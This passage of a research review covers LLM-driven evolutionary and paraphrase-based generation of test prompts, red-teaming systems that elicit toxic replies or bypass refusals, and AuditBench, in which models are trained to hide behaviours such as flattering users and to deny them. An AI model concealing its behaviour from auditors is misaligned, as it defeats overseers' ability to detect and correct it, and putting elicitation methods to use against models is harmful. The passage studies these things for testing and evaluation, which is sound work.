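Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum (2026), in *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics*, a tutorial, describe a language model used for mutation as a probability distribution

q(x′ | r)

where r is everything the mutation prompt tells the model about the problem and the search so far, and x′ is the child. Changing the parent, the instruction or the examples changes r and therefore the likely children. Settings such as temperature, along with any checks on the output, also shape the distribution.

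Selection can only choose among the children that q produces. Suppose a target model fails only on a certain sentence structure, and the mutator produces that structure once in a thousand mutations, whatever the parent. A run with 600 children then has a 55% chance of never producing it. Unless the prompts or settings change, an evolutionary search that uses a language model as its mutator is limited by how narrow that model's outputs are.

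A genetic algorithm does not fully inherit this behaviour. It keeps many parents, and crossover combines two of them in one prompt, which changes r in a way that a single chain never does. Selection may also push the population away from the model's usual wordings if those score badly. Gurkan and colleagues leave open how selection and convergence interact, but there are signs that the model's habits persist in working searches. In *An Evolutionary Framework for Automatic Optimization Benchmark Generation via Large Language Models* (2026), which evolves mathematical formulas, the model produced offspring by repeatedly applying four types of edit. One was changing constants and variable indices, which resembles swapping synonyms. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) notes that modern systems often shrink their populations to dozens or low hundreds of candidates to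 limit costs, which leaves fewer different parents.

Random edits would not necessarily work better than the model's. In the 2026 paper on *EvoMO-SR*, which evolves formulas to fit data, replacing the model's mutations with random ones lowered accuracy over five runs on two datasets. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) reports that searches with larger average changes between parent and child ended with worse results. This association almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for how often children improved on their parents, which suggests that large changes hurt mainly because they produce improvements less often. Small, sensible edits help when the goal is one good solution, but they are a disadvantage for a tester who wants to find many different failures.

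### Asking for a small or a large change

Small and large edits have different uses, so an obvious step is to tell the model how much to change. *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a series of increasingly strict instructions for editing code. The first is to change only a given percentage of the code, and the third adds that the model may not change more or less than that.

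*ELMER* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) directly tested whether a model makes changes of the requested size. The system evolves rules for trading on financial markets. A language model with 8 billion parameters edits an English description of the rules, then translates the new description into a program. The system asks for each mutation at low, medium or high strength. To measure the actual change, the researchers ran the parent and child programs on the same market data and calculated the share of time steps at which the two programs' trading signals differed.

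| Version of the model | Rank correlation between requested and actual change |
|---|---|
| Strength stated only as a word in the prompt | 0.018 |
| Also trained on examples labelled with their measured change | 0.310 |
| Further trained to prefer the child closer to the requested strength | 0.824 |

The word alone had practically no effect. In the last version, training compared two children of the same parent and rewarded the one whose measured change better matched the request. Requests for a medium change still led to a wide range of changes.

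A larger model might follow a request for a small change better without extra training, and a program's behaviour on market data is not the same as a prompt's meaning. But Siper and colleagues point out that a tiny edit to a program can alter nearly every action, while a long rewrite can leave its behaviour unchanged. The same problem applies to prompts, since deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning. A tester who asks for a slight rewording therefore still has to compare the result with the seed.

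Asking the mutator to assess its own work is not a safe substitute for verifying it. *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) audited language models as mutators in a word-guessing game that ranks every guess by its closeness to a hidden word. The mutation prompts requested four sizes of change. With each guess, the model estimated the probability that the guess would rank among the 100 closest words, and the audit graded these estimates rather than the size of the changes.

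| Mutator | Average stated probability | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

The forecasts could still help to decide which proposals to check first, because a successful guess had usually received a higher probability than an unsuccessful one. The models' explanations for their guesses were less useful. In 754 replayed mutations, Pan and colleagues replaced the parent's explanation with an unrelated one, with filler or with nothing, and found no detectable effect on the next guess. These are fairly small models, and guessing a hidden word differs from judging whether two questions are equivalent. Even so, a mutator's report that it kept the meaning is weak evidence unless someone has tested how often such reports are right.

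### Variety without evolution

The cycles appear when a model keeps rewriting its own output, so a tester can avoid them by generating every variant from the seed. In the experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues, most of the restructuring happened in the first paraphrase, and later rounds mainly swapped words and phrases. Rewriting the seed twenty times therefore gives the model twenty chances to restructure it, instead of the one it gets in a chain of twenty rewrites. Returning to the seed also keeps small errors from building up over generations.

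Separate samples can still repeat each other. If a model produces the same rewording 30% of the time, about 15 of 50 samples will be identical. The simplest fix is to vary the instruction, which Faghih and colleagues did by adding hints about clause order and tone. The large differences between the 50 instructions of Gurkan and colleagues suggest that it is worth trying a few.

Wahle takes a more systematic approach, dividing paraphrases into types by the kind of linguistic change and training models on them. When such models reworded the instructions for other tasks, results improved on average by 6.4% for writing titles, 6.0% for completing texts and 6.3% for summaries. His aim was to improve performance, but a tester could try each type to see which ones make a target model perform worse.

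A tester can also use several paraphrasing models. This may help only modestly, since alternating models did not break the cycles in a chain, although the models in the program experiment differed greatly in how much they explored. Another option is to ask for many different versions in one reply, so that the model writes each version with the earlier ones in its context. The tester can explicitly ask for unusual wordings too, but checking the results against the seed then matters more, because improbable paraphrases lost more meaning in the experiments described above.

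These experiments are simple to run. The rewrites do not depend on the target model's replies, so the tester can produce them in parallel and reuse them for every target. The tester can also use them to estimate how common failures are, which is not possible with evolved prompts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence for prompts that one model writes in bulk. The researchers trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, and to avoid admitting it. An investigating agent, itself a language model, then questioned each target model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers gave the agent different tools and counted how often one of its guesses was right.

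| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus a special way of prompting that the agent uses by hand | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, plus an auxiliary model that writes many varied prompts for that technique | 51.6–58.0% |

Three special techniques, such as having the target model continue plain text instead of answering a message, did not help by themselves. Combined with the auxiliary model, they were the three best of the 13 set-ups tested, ahead of tools that examine the target model's internals.

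The result supports bulk prompting more clearly than variety. The auxiliary model supplied both more prompts and more varied ones, and the main comparison does not separate the two effects. The gains were largest for target models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On these, the best tool reached a success rate of 82.6% or 86.6%, depending on how the researchers had trained the model against confessing. The gains were modest for models that had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared under the stricter training against confessing.

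Petri, another tool in the study, is an automated auditor that expands a list of seed instructions into conversations with the target. With Petri's standard list, which covers a fairly narrow set of scenarios, the agent's overall success rate was 30.9%, lower than with ordinary conversation. The agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary conversation, but found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60. These tools are useful for coverage, but they do not show whether a model answers one question consistently.

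### Reworded benchmarks

Large studies of benchmark questions have already obtained clear results from ordinary paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) used nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five rewordings of each question, and 34 models answered the original and all five. The answer options and their order stayed the same, and the researchers always took each model's most probable answer to avoid random sampling.

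On average, models gave at least two different answers across the six wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. To see the effect on scores, Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 versions of each test by picking one wording of every question at random. On MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, 28 models scored higher on the original than on the typical reworded version, five scored about the same and one scored lower. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 between original and reworded scores on every benchmark.

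Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, those that more often gave the same answer to every wording of a question were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, because some weak models repeated the same wrong answer however the question was phrased.

The reason most scores fell is less certain. The researchers suggest that models may have seen the original questions during training, especially those in older benchmarks, but the link to benchmark age was not statistically significant with only six benchmarks. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the question. The researchers prompted GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning and avoid negations, but they did not systematically compare the paraphrases with the originals, and they leave manual checks to future work.

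Instead, they argue from the models' answers. The number of different answers to a question rose steadily as they added paraphrases, and rose the same way when they added them in reverse order. But adding a paraphrase can never lower this number, and unfaithful paraphrases would raise it too. The first and fifth paraphrases also led to the same average accuracy, 0.54. That makes it unlikely that one was much worse than the other, but both could contain the same share of altered questions. The prompt also told the paraphraser to complete any sentence fragment naturally. In HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks how a passage continues, this could add an ending and so change the task.

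Even a small share of altered questions would matter. Suppose a model answers 80% of the original questions correctly and wording has no effect on it. If 10% of the rewordings change the correct answer but the answer key stays the same, its score falls to about 72%. That 10% is plausible, since Rasool and colleagues found a higher share in their samples. Faghih and colleagues did filter their rewordings for equivalence, so their finding that wording typically has a small effect on overall accuracy is more trustworthy.

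The stable ranking is easier to accept without a check on meaning. Under the same assumptions, a model that scored 60% on the originals would fall to about 54%, still below the one that fell from 80% to 72%. Unchecked paraphrases can therefore be good enough for comparing models, but to measure how much rewording lowers any one model's score, someone has to read at least a sample of the paraphrases beside their originals.

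## Evolutionary search compared with other ways of writing test prompts

Ordinary paraphrases already expose some failures, and a tester can produce them in parallel with one model call each. A genetic algorithm is worth the extra work only if it finds more failures, or more varied ones, with the same number of model calls, so any comparison has to account for how many prompts each method can try. Suppose a method writes prompts without using earlier results, and each prompt has a 1% chance of causing a failure. It will find at least one failure in about 39% of runs of 50 prompts, and in practically every run of 2,000. A search allowed 2,000 prompts will therefore beat a method allowed 50, even if its prompts are no more likely to cause failures.

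The baseline also affects what a comparison can show. In a typical evolutionary system, a language model rewrites the prompts, often under instructions to make them more provocative, and selection keeps the highest-scoring ones. If the system beats a fixed list of questions, the reason could be the rewriting, the instructions or the selection. To isolate the effect of selection, the baseline would have to use the same model and instructions but keep prompts regardless of their scores.

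Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) made the oldest comparison considered here, between people and algorithms, in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. Corbo, Bancale and colleagues (2025) tested an evolutionary search against random choice and against published lists of prompts in *How Toxic Can You Get?*. Wang and colleagues compared evolved prompts with those from trained prompt writers in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. Shelar and Desell's two speciation studies, *Diversifying Toxicity Search* and the later *Incremental Speciation*, mainly compare evolutionary searches with each other.

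| Study | Equal budgets? | Measured variety? | Checked meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozes and colleagues | No | No | Sentiment only |
| Corbo and colleagues | Equal tests, unequal time | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes for trained writers, unclear for evolved prompts | Yes | No |
| Shelar and Desell, *Diversifying Toxicity Search* | Equal generations | Yes | No |
| Shelar and Desell, *Incremental Speciation* | Equal numbers of prompts | Yes | No |

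None of the five includes a rival that isolates selection.

### Against people

Mozes and colleagues hired 43 crowdworkers to edit four film reviews each, replacing single words to try to make a classifier mistake a positive review for a negative one or the reverse. They told the workers to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, the workers saw the classifier's new prediction, with the words that most influenced it highlighted. Four algorithms then attacked the same 170 reviews, and other crowdworkers rated the sentiment and naturalness of all the results.

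One of the algorithms was a faster variant of the 2018 genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. SememePSO also keeps a population, but searches with particle swarm optimization. TextFooler works through the words in order of their importance to the classifier, and BAE takes its replacements from a masked language model.

| Source of edits | Fooled the classifier | Kept the sentiment, among successes | Both | Queries per success |
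|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

The "both" column is the product of the two columns before it. It is approximate because the researchers left out texts that the raters scored as exactly neutral. The query counts cover only successes that kept the sentiment.

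By this measure, crowdworkers did about as well as the genetic algorithm. They fooled the classifier more often, but fewer of their successful edits kept the sentiment. The raters found no reliable difference in naturalness between the two, and about a third of the edited reviews in each group had more grammatical errors than the originals. The crowdworkers may have changed the sentiment because they could watch the classifier's confidence fall, and altering what a review says is an easy way to lower it. Of their edits that did not fool the classifier, 90% kept the sentiment.

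The difference in the number of queries is much larger than the table suggests, since failed attempts also use queries. The genetic algorithm used about 8,000 on each failure, and people used 17.5. When failures are included, each usable edit took roughly 19,000 queries for the genetic algorithm and 50 for people. However, the human figure leaves out the queries used for highlighting, which takes one per word, or about 200 for a 200-word review. It also leaves out the workers' time, which averaged 111 minutes for four reviews.

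People can't realistically try thousands of edits, so Mozes and colleagues warn against comparing the success rates directly and suggest limiting the algorithms to the number of attempts a person makes. That would probably make the genetic algorithm much less successful, because the first generation of the 2018 version alone contains 60 edited texts.

TextFooler, which keeps no population, is a stronger competitor because it succeeded almost every time with about a seventh of the queries. In the 2018 paper, where both methods chose from the same synonyms, a greedy search did far worse than the genetic algorithm. In this comparison, each algorithm had its own rules for allowed replacements, so the results are weak evidence about which search method is better. They do suggest that permissive rules can matter more than a population.

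TextFooler's 93% also looks less impressive given that Morris and colleagues saw its success rate fall below 20% when they enforced stricter limits on meaning and grammar. A review can keep its overall sentiment even when the meaning of a sentence changes. In one published example, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", and the raters still considered the review very negative.

### Against random choice and fixed lists

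Corbo and colleagues built EvoTox, a system that searches for prompts that draw toxic replies. It starts from one question in a published collection of risky questions. In each generation, a language model rewrites the current prompt five times, each time with a different instruction to make it likely to draw a certain kind of toxic reply, such as an insulting or a sexist one. The target model answers all five versions, and Google's moderation service Perspective scores the answers from 0 to 1. The version whose answer scores highest becomes the next prompt, unless the current prompt's answer scored higher. EvoTox resembles a genetic algorithm but is simpler, since its population is a single prompt and it has no crossover.

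Each EvoTox session lasted ten generations, or 50 tests, and every rival method also had 50 tests. One rival drew questions at random from the collection that supplied EvoTox's seeds. Others used published lists of harmful requests or known techniques for getting around refusals. The researchers tested four target models of 7 to 671 billion parameters. They ran 100 sessions for each combination of a target and a rewriting model, and compared the highest score from each session.

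EvoTox beat every rival on every combination, with an effect size above 0.9. This means a randomly chosen EvoTox session had a more than 90% chance of beating a randomly chosen session of the rival; 0.5 would mean no difference. Rewriting prompts made sessions take 22% to 35% longer on the three targets the researchers timed. Random choice could try 61 to 68 questions in the time EvoTox needs for 50 tests, but the extra questions would probably not close such a large gap.

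The result is harder to credit to evolution. Random choice from a list lacks the rewriting model and the provocative instructions as well as selection, so comparing it with EvoTox doesn't isolate the effect of selection. No rival method rewrote the seed 50 times under the same five instructions while ignoring the scores. EvoTox's average score rose over the generations, but this was almost inevitable because the system never replaces a parent with a lower-scoring prompt. The best score among unselected rewrites would also rise as their number grew to 50.

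Comparisons between versions of EvoTox suggest that the choice of rewriting model has a clearer effect than the feedback given to it. Giving the model the parent prompt's score made no significant difference to the typical result. Adding the history of recent rewrites as well generally made the result worse, perhaps because the longer input distracted the model. Using an uncensored model to rewrite the test prompts produced higher scores than having the target rewrite its own, but a larger rewriting model was not necessarily better.

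One change, halving the fitness of any prompt that scores above 0.35, did help to find extreme cases. The version with this change produced the highest score in 54% of the combinations. The change makes the search less likely to settle on its first success, so it serves a similar purpose to novelty search.

The scoring also favours EvoTox because EvoTox selects for toxicity. The techniques for getting around refusals are designed to make a model comply, and a model that politely answers a dangerous request may get a low toxicity score. AutoDAN, an evolutionary method of this kind, had the lowest refusal rate in the study but significantly lower toxicity than EvoTox. The experiment therefore shows that EvoTox is better at drawing out toxic language in 50 tests, but not that it is better at finding failures in general.

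Corbo and colleagues checked that the toxicity was real by having 30 psychologists and psychotherapists rate the toxicity of a sample of replies from 1 to 5. Replies to the seeds averaged 1.6, and replies to the evolved prompts 4.5. In a separate survey, 81 people judged the evolved prompts slightly less fluent than the unedited questions, but more fluent than the prompts meant to get around refusals. Raters were moderately consistent about toxicity but often disagreed about which prompts were more fluent.

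However, nobody checked whether the evolved prompts kept the meaning of their seeds. The seeds come from a collection of requests for harmful information, while Perspective's categories include insults, threats and profanity. A rewrite can raise the score by eliciting abuse that the seed didn't request, and the five instructions encourage this.

The study doesn't measure variety among the prompts either. Its closest substitute is a count of how often each of the five instructions produced the winning rewrite. The most successful instruction did so up to 32% of the time, compared with an expected 20% if all five worked equally well.

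### Against trained prompt writers

Wang and colleagues measured both failures and variety by sorting the prompts from every method into their grid of 154 cells. A prompt's score is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is unsafe. The QD-Score adds up the best score in each cell, so it can be at most 154. The table gives the QD-Score for three target models and, in brackets, the share of cells filled.

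| Source of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published datasets | 6.6 (11%) | 2.2 (12%) | 3.1 (13%) |
| The datasets after refinement by PAIR | 29.6 (37%) | 34.8 (32%) | 51.3 (35%) |
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| Ruby Teaming | 45.5 (58%) | 74.8 (82%) | 64.6 (54%) |
| Writer trained on examples for each cell | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
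| GFlowNets | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

PAIR uses a language model to improve prompts with feedback from the target model. Ruby Teaming adds a memory of earlier successes to Rainbow Teaming. The GFlowNet method trains one model to generate prompts with probability proportional to their reward, which gives more varied prompts than training it only to maximize the reward.

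Rainbow Teaming evolved prompts from the fixed, published datasets and raised their QD-Score about fivefold on Llama and by much more on Gemma and Qwen. PAIR, which searches without a grid, nearly matched Rainbow Teaming on Llama but fell further behind on the other two models, mainly because its prompts covered fewer grid cells.

The trained writers did better still. Even the one trained only on examples, not on the target's replies, beat Rainbow Teaming on all three models. But the trained writers had an advantage because they learned from the PAIR-refined prompts, while Rainbow and Ruby Teaming started from the original datasets. The researchers matched the number of evaluations and training steps, but Rainbow Teaming has no training steps, so it isn't clear how they matched its budget. A fairer test would start every method from the same prompts and count the calls PAIR had already used.

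Among the trained writers, Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming did better mostly because it found failures in more cells. Those failures were no more severe on average. On Llama, the average score in a filled cell was about 0.69, compared with 0.70 for GFlowNets. The method was also faster, taking about 48 hours against 112 for the same number of evaluations, because it trains several writers in parallel.

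A smaller experiment shows where the improvement came from. Using several writers instead of one raised both measures. Storing the writers' prompts in a grid raised both measures again, and rewarding each writer for reaching the requested cell raised them further. The grid therefore helped even though training had replaced mutation.

Training rewards the method for filling the same grid that the researchers used to grade it, so some of its advantage might come from fitting the quirks of the models that act as judges. Wang and colleagues tested this by having a different model relabel the styles. The QD-Scores fell slightly, to 96.2, 91.9 and 117.4, but remained well above those of GFlowNets. This check covered only the styles, because the scores for unsafe replies still came from the original classifier. An independent check of the replies would have been more informative, since Samvelyan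 and colleagues had found signs that their search could exploit such a classifier.

The prompts also worked on models that were not used in training. The researchers sent prompts written for Gemma 2 9B to five other models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat, and those from Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming again gave the best results. A tester who can reuse prompts in this way can test several models with the prompts from one search.

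### With and without species

The first experiments with ToxSearch, which did not divide prompts into species, compared its editing operators under a fixed number of queries. Shelar and Desell report that small edits gave the best balance of variety and toxicity. These edits were synonym and antonym replacement, masked-word prediction, negation and back-translation. Antonym replacement and negation change a prompt's meaning by design.

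In *Diversifying Toxicity Search*, Shelar and Desell ran the search five times with species and five times without, starting from 100 questions and continuing for 50 generations. The highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without. These are the best scores from all five runs, and a single lucky reply can produce a high score. The median of the ten best prompts is more convincing, at 0.66 against 0.45. (The paper also mentions a maximum of 1.0 for the search with species, but does not explain how this fits with 0.73.)

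The improvement was limited to the most extreme prompts. 95% of prompts scored below 0.30 with species and below 0.31 without. The prompts from the search with species also covered more topics and were more evenly spread among them. But the researchers matched the runs by number of generations, and the number of children in a generation depends on how many parents the algorithm uses. A run with more children would probably find a higher maximum and more topics. The paper describes its results as preliminary.

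*Incremental Speciation* has a better design because every version started with the same 50 prompts and used 2,000 evaluations in each of its ten runs. Shelar and Desell averaged the scores of the 50 best prompts in each run, then took the median of these averages over the ten runs.

| Version of the search | Median score of the top 50 | Median number of species |
|---|---|---|
| Density-based grouping, embeddings | 0.80 | 55 |
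| Density-based grouping, entailment | 0.80 | 2 |
| Leader-follower grouping, embeddings | 0.69 | 89 |
| Leader-follower grouping, entailment | 0.63 | 60.5 |
| No species | 0.60 | None |

Density-based grouping looks better than leader-follower grouping, but the results varied too much between runs to establish which gives higher scores. Its estimated advantage was 0.05 with embeddings (95% interval −0.11 to 0.22) and 0.16 with entailment (95% interval from just below zero to 0.32), and both intervals include zero. The researchers did not calculate an interval for the difference between searching with and without species. The gap of 0.20 between the medians suggests a difference, but with only ten runs that varied this much, it may overstate or understate the true size.

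Even if the gap is real, separate species may not be the cause. The density-based search with entailment tied for the highest median with almost no separation between species. It put about 99.5% of its grouped prompts in one species, and four of its ten runs ended with only one species. The search without species also differs in which prompts it keeps and which may become parents. The density-based versions discard nothing and let ungrouped prompts become parents, which may have helped them. Shelar and Desell therefore describe their results as comparisons of complete systems.

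Variety among the top 50 prompts fell in every version, and neither grouping method reliably slowed the decline. Density-based grouping did better than the other method by an estimated 0.05 with embeddings and worse by 0.02 with entailment, but both intervals again included zero.

The grouping did affect which topics the high-scoring prompts covered. With density-based grouping and embeddings, 21 species had a best member that scored above 0.9, and they had 20 different topic labels. With entailment, 70 ungrouped prompts scored in the same range but covered only seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single seed about attacking databases. The two counts are not quite comparable, because a species counts once however many rewordings it contains, while every ungrouped prompt counts separately. This makes repetition easier to see among the ungrouped prompts. The difference in topics is still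 large, and the fitness scores alone would not have shown it, since both versions reached 0.80.

It also agrees with the earlier test on stored prompts, in which 1.7% of the prompts grouped by density were off topic with embeddings, compared with 80.6% with entailment. These rates measure how well a prompt fits its species, not how far it has moved from its seed, because a species can be about one topic even if every prompt in it asks something new.

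The scores from the two studies cannot be combined because the earlier study used Perspective's toxicity score and the later one used OpenAI's moderation score for illicit content. In both, the same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and answered them, so the methods might rank differently with another pairing of models.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares evolved variants with paraphrases from a single model using the same resources and the same check on meaning. Song and colleagues come closest by comparing GAAP's paraphrases with ChatGPT's, but they measured how well the variants helped estimate uncertainty, and their algorithm does not select for failures.

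Checking whether variants kept their meaning could reverse the result. In an invented example, evolution and paraphrasing can each test 600 variants. Evolution produces 150 apparent failures, but readers find that only 30% of those variants kept the original meaning, which leaves 45 genuine failures. Paraphrasing produces only 60 apparent failures, but 90% of those variants kept the meaning, which leaves 54. The studies above report how many high-scoring replies a method finds with a certain scorer and budget, but not how many of its variants kept their meaning.

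They also cannot show how often the failures would happen in ordinary use. The language-model experiments start from collections of harmful requests and keep the prompts that score well. Fluency ratings like those for EvoTox make it more plausible that a person could write such a prompt, but they are not evidence that many people do. Most of the models tested are also fairly small, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

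The missing experiment would not need any new technique. It could use seed questions with known answers and give three methods the same total number of model calls, including those for writing and checking the variants:

- Evolution chooses its parents by how often they make the target fail.
- The same evolutionary system chooses its parents at random.
- The same language model writes fresh paraphrases of the seed, with varied instructions.

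People who do not know which method wrote a variant would then judge whether it has the same answer as its seed. The researchers would send the variants that passed to the target several more times, then count the failures that recurred and how many kinds there were. A difference between the two evolutionary methods would show the effect of selection. If evolution with randomly chosen parents did better than fresh paraphrasing, the benefit would come from combining and building on earlier rewrites, and testers could get it without scoring prompts during the search.

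## Human ratings of whether edited text keeps its meaning

Most studies that asked people whether edited text keeps its meaning date from 2020 to 2023 and concern attacks that try to fool text classifiers, usually by swapping single words. Ratings of paraphrases written by language models are more recent, and most come from small checks within papers on other subjects.

### Asking about similarity or about meaning

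Many early studies asked people how similar two texts were. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, offers a ready-made form for this, with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". Morris and colleagues argue that this question favours attacks that swap words, because two sentences that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. For example, many people would call "Which planets have moons?" and "Which planets have no moons?" highly similar.

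They therefore showed workers the original and edited texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked how strongly the workers agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks per combination of attack method and dataset. Texts edited by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those edited by the 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70. Both averages are below 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues propose. They do not report ratings of the same texts under both questions, so it is unclear how much the similarity question inflates ratings.

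Other evidence also suggests that wording affects raters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* cites an experiment in which researchers paraphrased the guidelines for a labelling task. The annotators confirmed that the task was the same, but agreement between them fell from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72. (Kappa is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

### Why swapped words change the meaning

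In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had workers rate individual word swaps rather than whole texts. For each of four attacks, the workers saw 100 swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 within a short fragment of text. They used a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, to rate whether each swap preserved the meaning.

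| Attack | Source of replacement words | Word pair alone | Within a fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Neighbouring word vectors | 3.88 | 3.47 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 3.83 | 2.70 |
| BERT-Attack | Predictions of a masked language model | 2.27 | 2.55 |
| BAE | Predictions of a masked language model | 1.64 | 1.85 |

Every average rating is on the "disagree" side. BAE does worst, even though it requires the embeddings of the two texts to be highly similar. Its masked language model proposes words that fit the sentence but may differ in meaning from the ones they replace.

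PWWS loses more than a point when readers see the context, probably because WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), Chiang and Lee give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". "Commend" is a synonym of "recommend" in this sense, but "urge" belongs to another sense, as in "the travel agent recommends not to travel". Of the 26,600 PWWS swaps they examined in news texts, 20.2% used a synonym for the right sense and 75.4% used a synonym for a different one. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

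Chiang and Lee used a program rather than readers to decide which sense each word had, and the program can be wrong. WordNet also lacks some replacements that a reader would accept. But their result agrees with the ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected, and it matters for GAAP, which also takes its replacements from WordNet. In Chiang and Lee's tests, requiring a minimum similarity between word vectors was only somewhat better than guessing at separating right senses from wrong ones, though it separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly.

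Hauser and colleagues go further and conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. No one rated the complete texts, so this figure is an estimate. If a share v of swaps is acceptable and the swaps are independent, then a text with i swaps is acceptable with probability

vⁱ

About a quarter of TextFooler's swaps passed, so a text with three swaps would have about a 1.6% chance of all three passing. Averaged over the actual numbers of swaps per text, the estimated chance of every swap passing is around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

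Hauser and colleagues consider these estimates optimistic, partly because readers probably judge several changes more harshly than one. But good swaps may cluster in certain texts, such as those with many common words that have close synonyms. In an extreme case, if a quarter of the texts contained only good swaps and the rest only bad ones, a quarter of the attacks would be valid. The individual ratings are therefore more reliable than the 96% to 99% estimates.

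### What stricter limits cost the attacks

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter limits for TextFooler. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum similarity between swapped words to 0.9. They then generated attacks with five minimum similarities between whole texts, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had people rate whether 100 examples of each kept their meaning. The average rating reached "agree" at 0.98.

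With these limits and a grammar check, ratings for the three datasets rose from 3.05–3.41 to 3.94–4.18. TextFooler's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points across five datasets, including a drop from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. The limit on words had the largest effect, since removing it alone brought success rates back up to between 53% and 87%.

The researchers also ran the genetic algorithm under the same limits, so that only the search method differed. On short film reviews, the genetic search found failures 12.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 10.6%, with almost the same ratings for meaning (4.11 and 4.06). But the genetic search used about 4,430 queries per text, about 160 times as many as the greedy search's 27.

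The fall in success probably overstates how many of the original attacks were invalid. Hauser and colleagues point out that strict similarity limits also discard some swaps that their workers accepted.

Some of the remaining attacks are not good English either. Chiang and Lee noticed that many of them only change the form of a word. In one published example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" changed the label the classifier gave a review. High similarity thresholds favour such edits because two forms of a word tend to have closer vectors than two synonyms. The grammar checker misses many of the resulting errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately broke about four verbs per text in 1,039 news texts, it reported an average of one error per text. Changes to a word's form mostly keep the meaning, though, so a classifier that changes its label because of them has a real weakness.

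### How the genetic attacks compare

In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant saw four texts from successful attacks beside the originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved as "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4). Participants also labelled other attacked texts as positive or negative without seeing the originals.

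| Attack | Type | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | Genetic | 2.67 | 84.2% |
| IGA | Genetic | 2.58 | 87.5% |
| TextFooler | Greedy | 2.47 | 85.9% |
| Kuleshov | Greedy | 2.09 | 86.8% |
| PWWS | Greedy | 2.09 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 2.07 | 71.1% |
| PSO | Particle swarm | 1.99 | 63.5% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 1.7 | 55.4% |
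| CLARE | Masked language model | 1.7 | 55.4% |

The average meaning rating across all attacks was 2.11, close to the rating "somehow". FGA, a faster version of the 2018 genetic attack, and IGA, another genetic attack, scored highest. However, both are limited to changing 20% of the words, while the study included texts from the other attacks with up to 40% changed. Meaning ratings fell as the share of changed words rose, so the 20% cap may explain why FGA and IGA scored higher. Their averages also come from only 58 and 66 ratings. PSO, which also evolves a population but has no such cap, scored below average.

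In the earlier ratings by Morris and colleagues, the 2018 genetic attack scored lower than TextFooler. The two attacks targeted different classifiers in that study, so the ratings do not show which search preserves meaning better.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose texts evenly across different amounts of change, to keep the comparison balanced. An attack's usual edits may be lighter or heavier than those in the sample, so the averages don't describe what a tester would get by running each attack.

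### Keeping the label is not keeping the meaning

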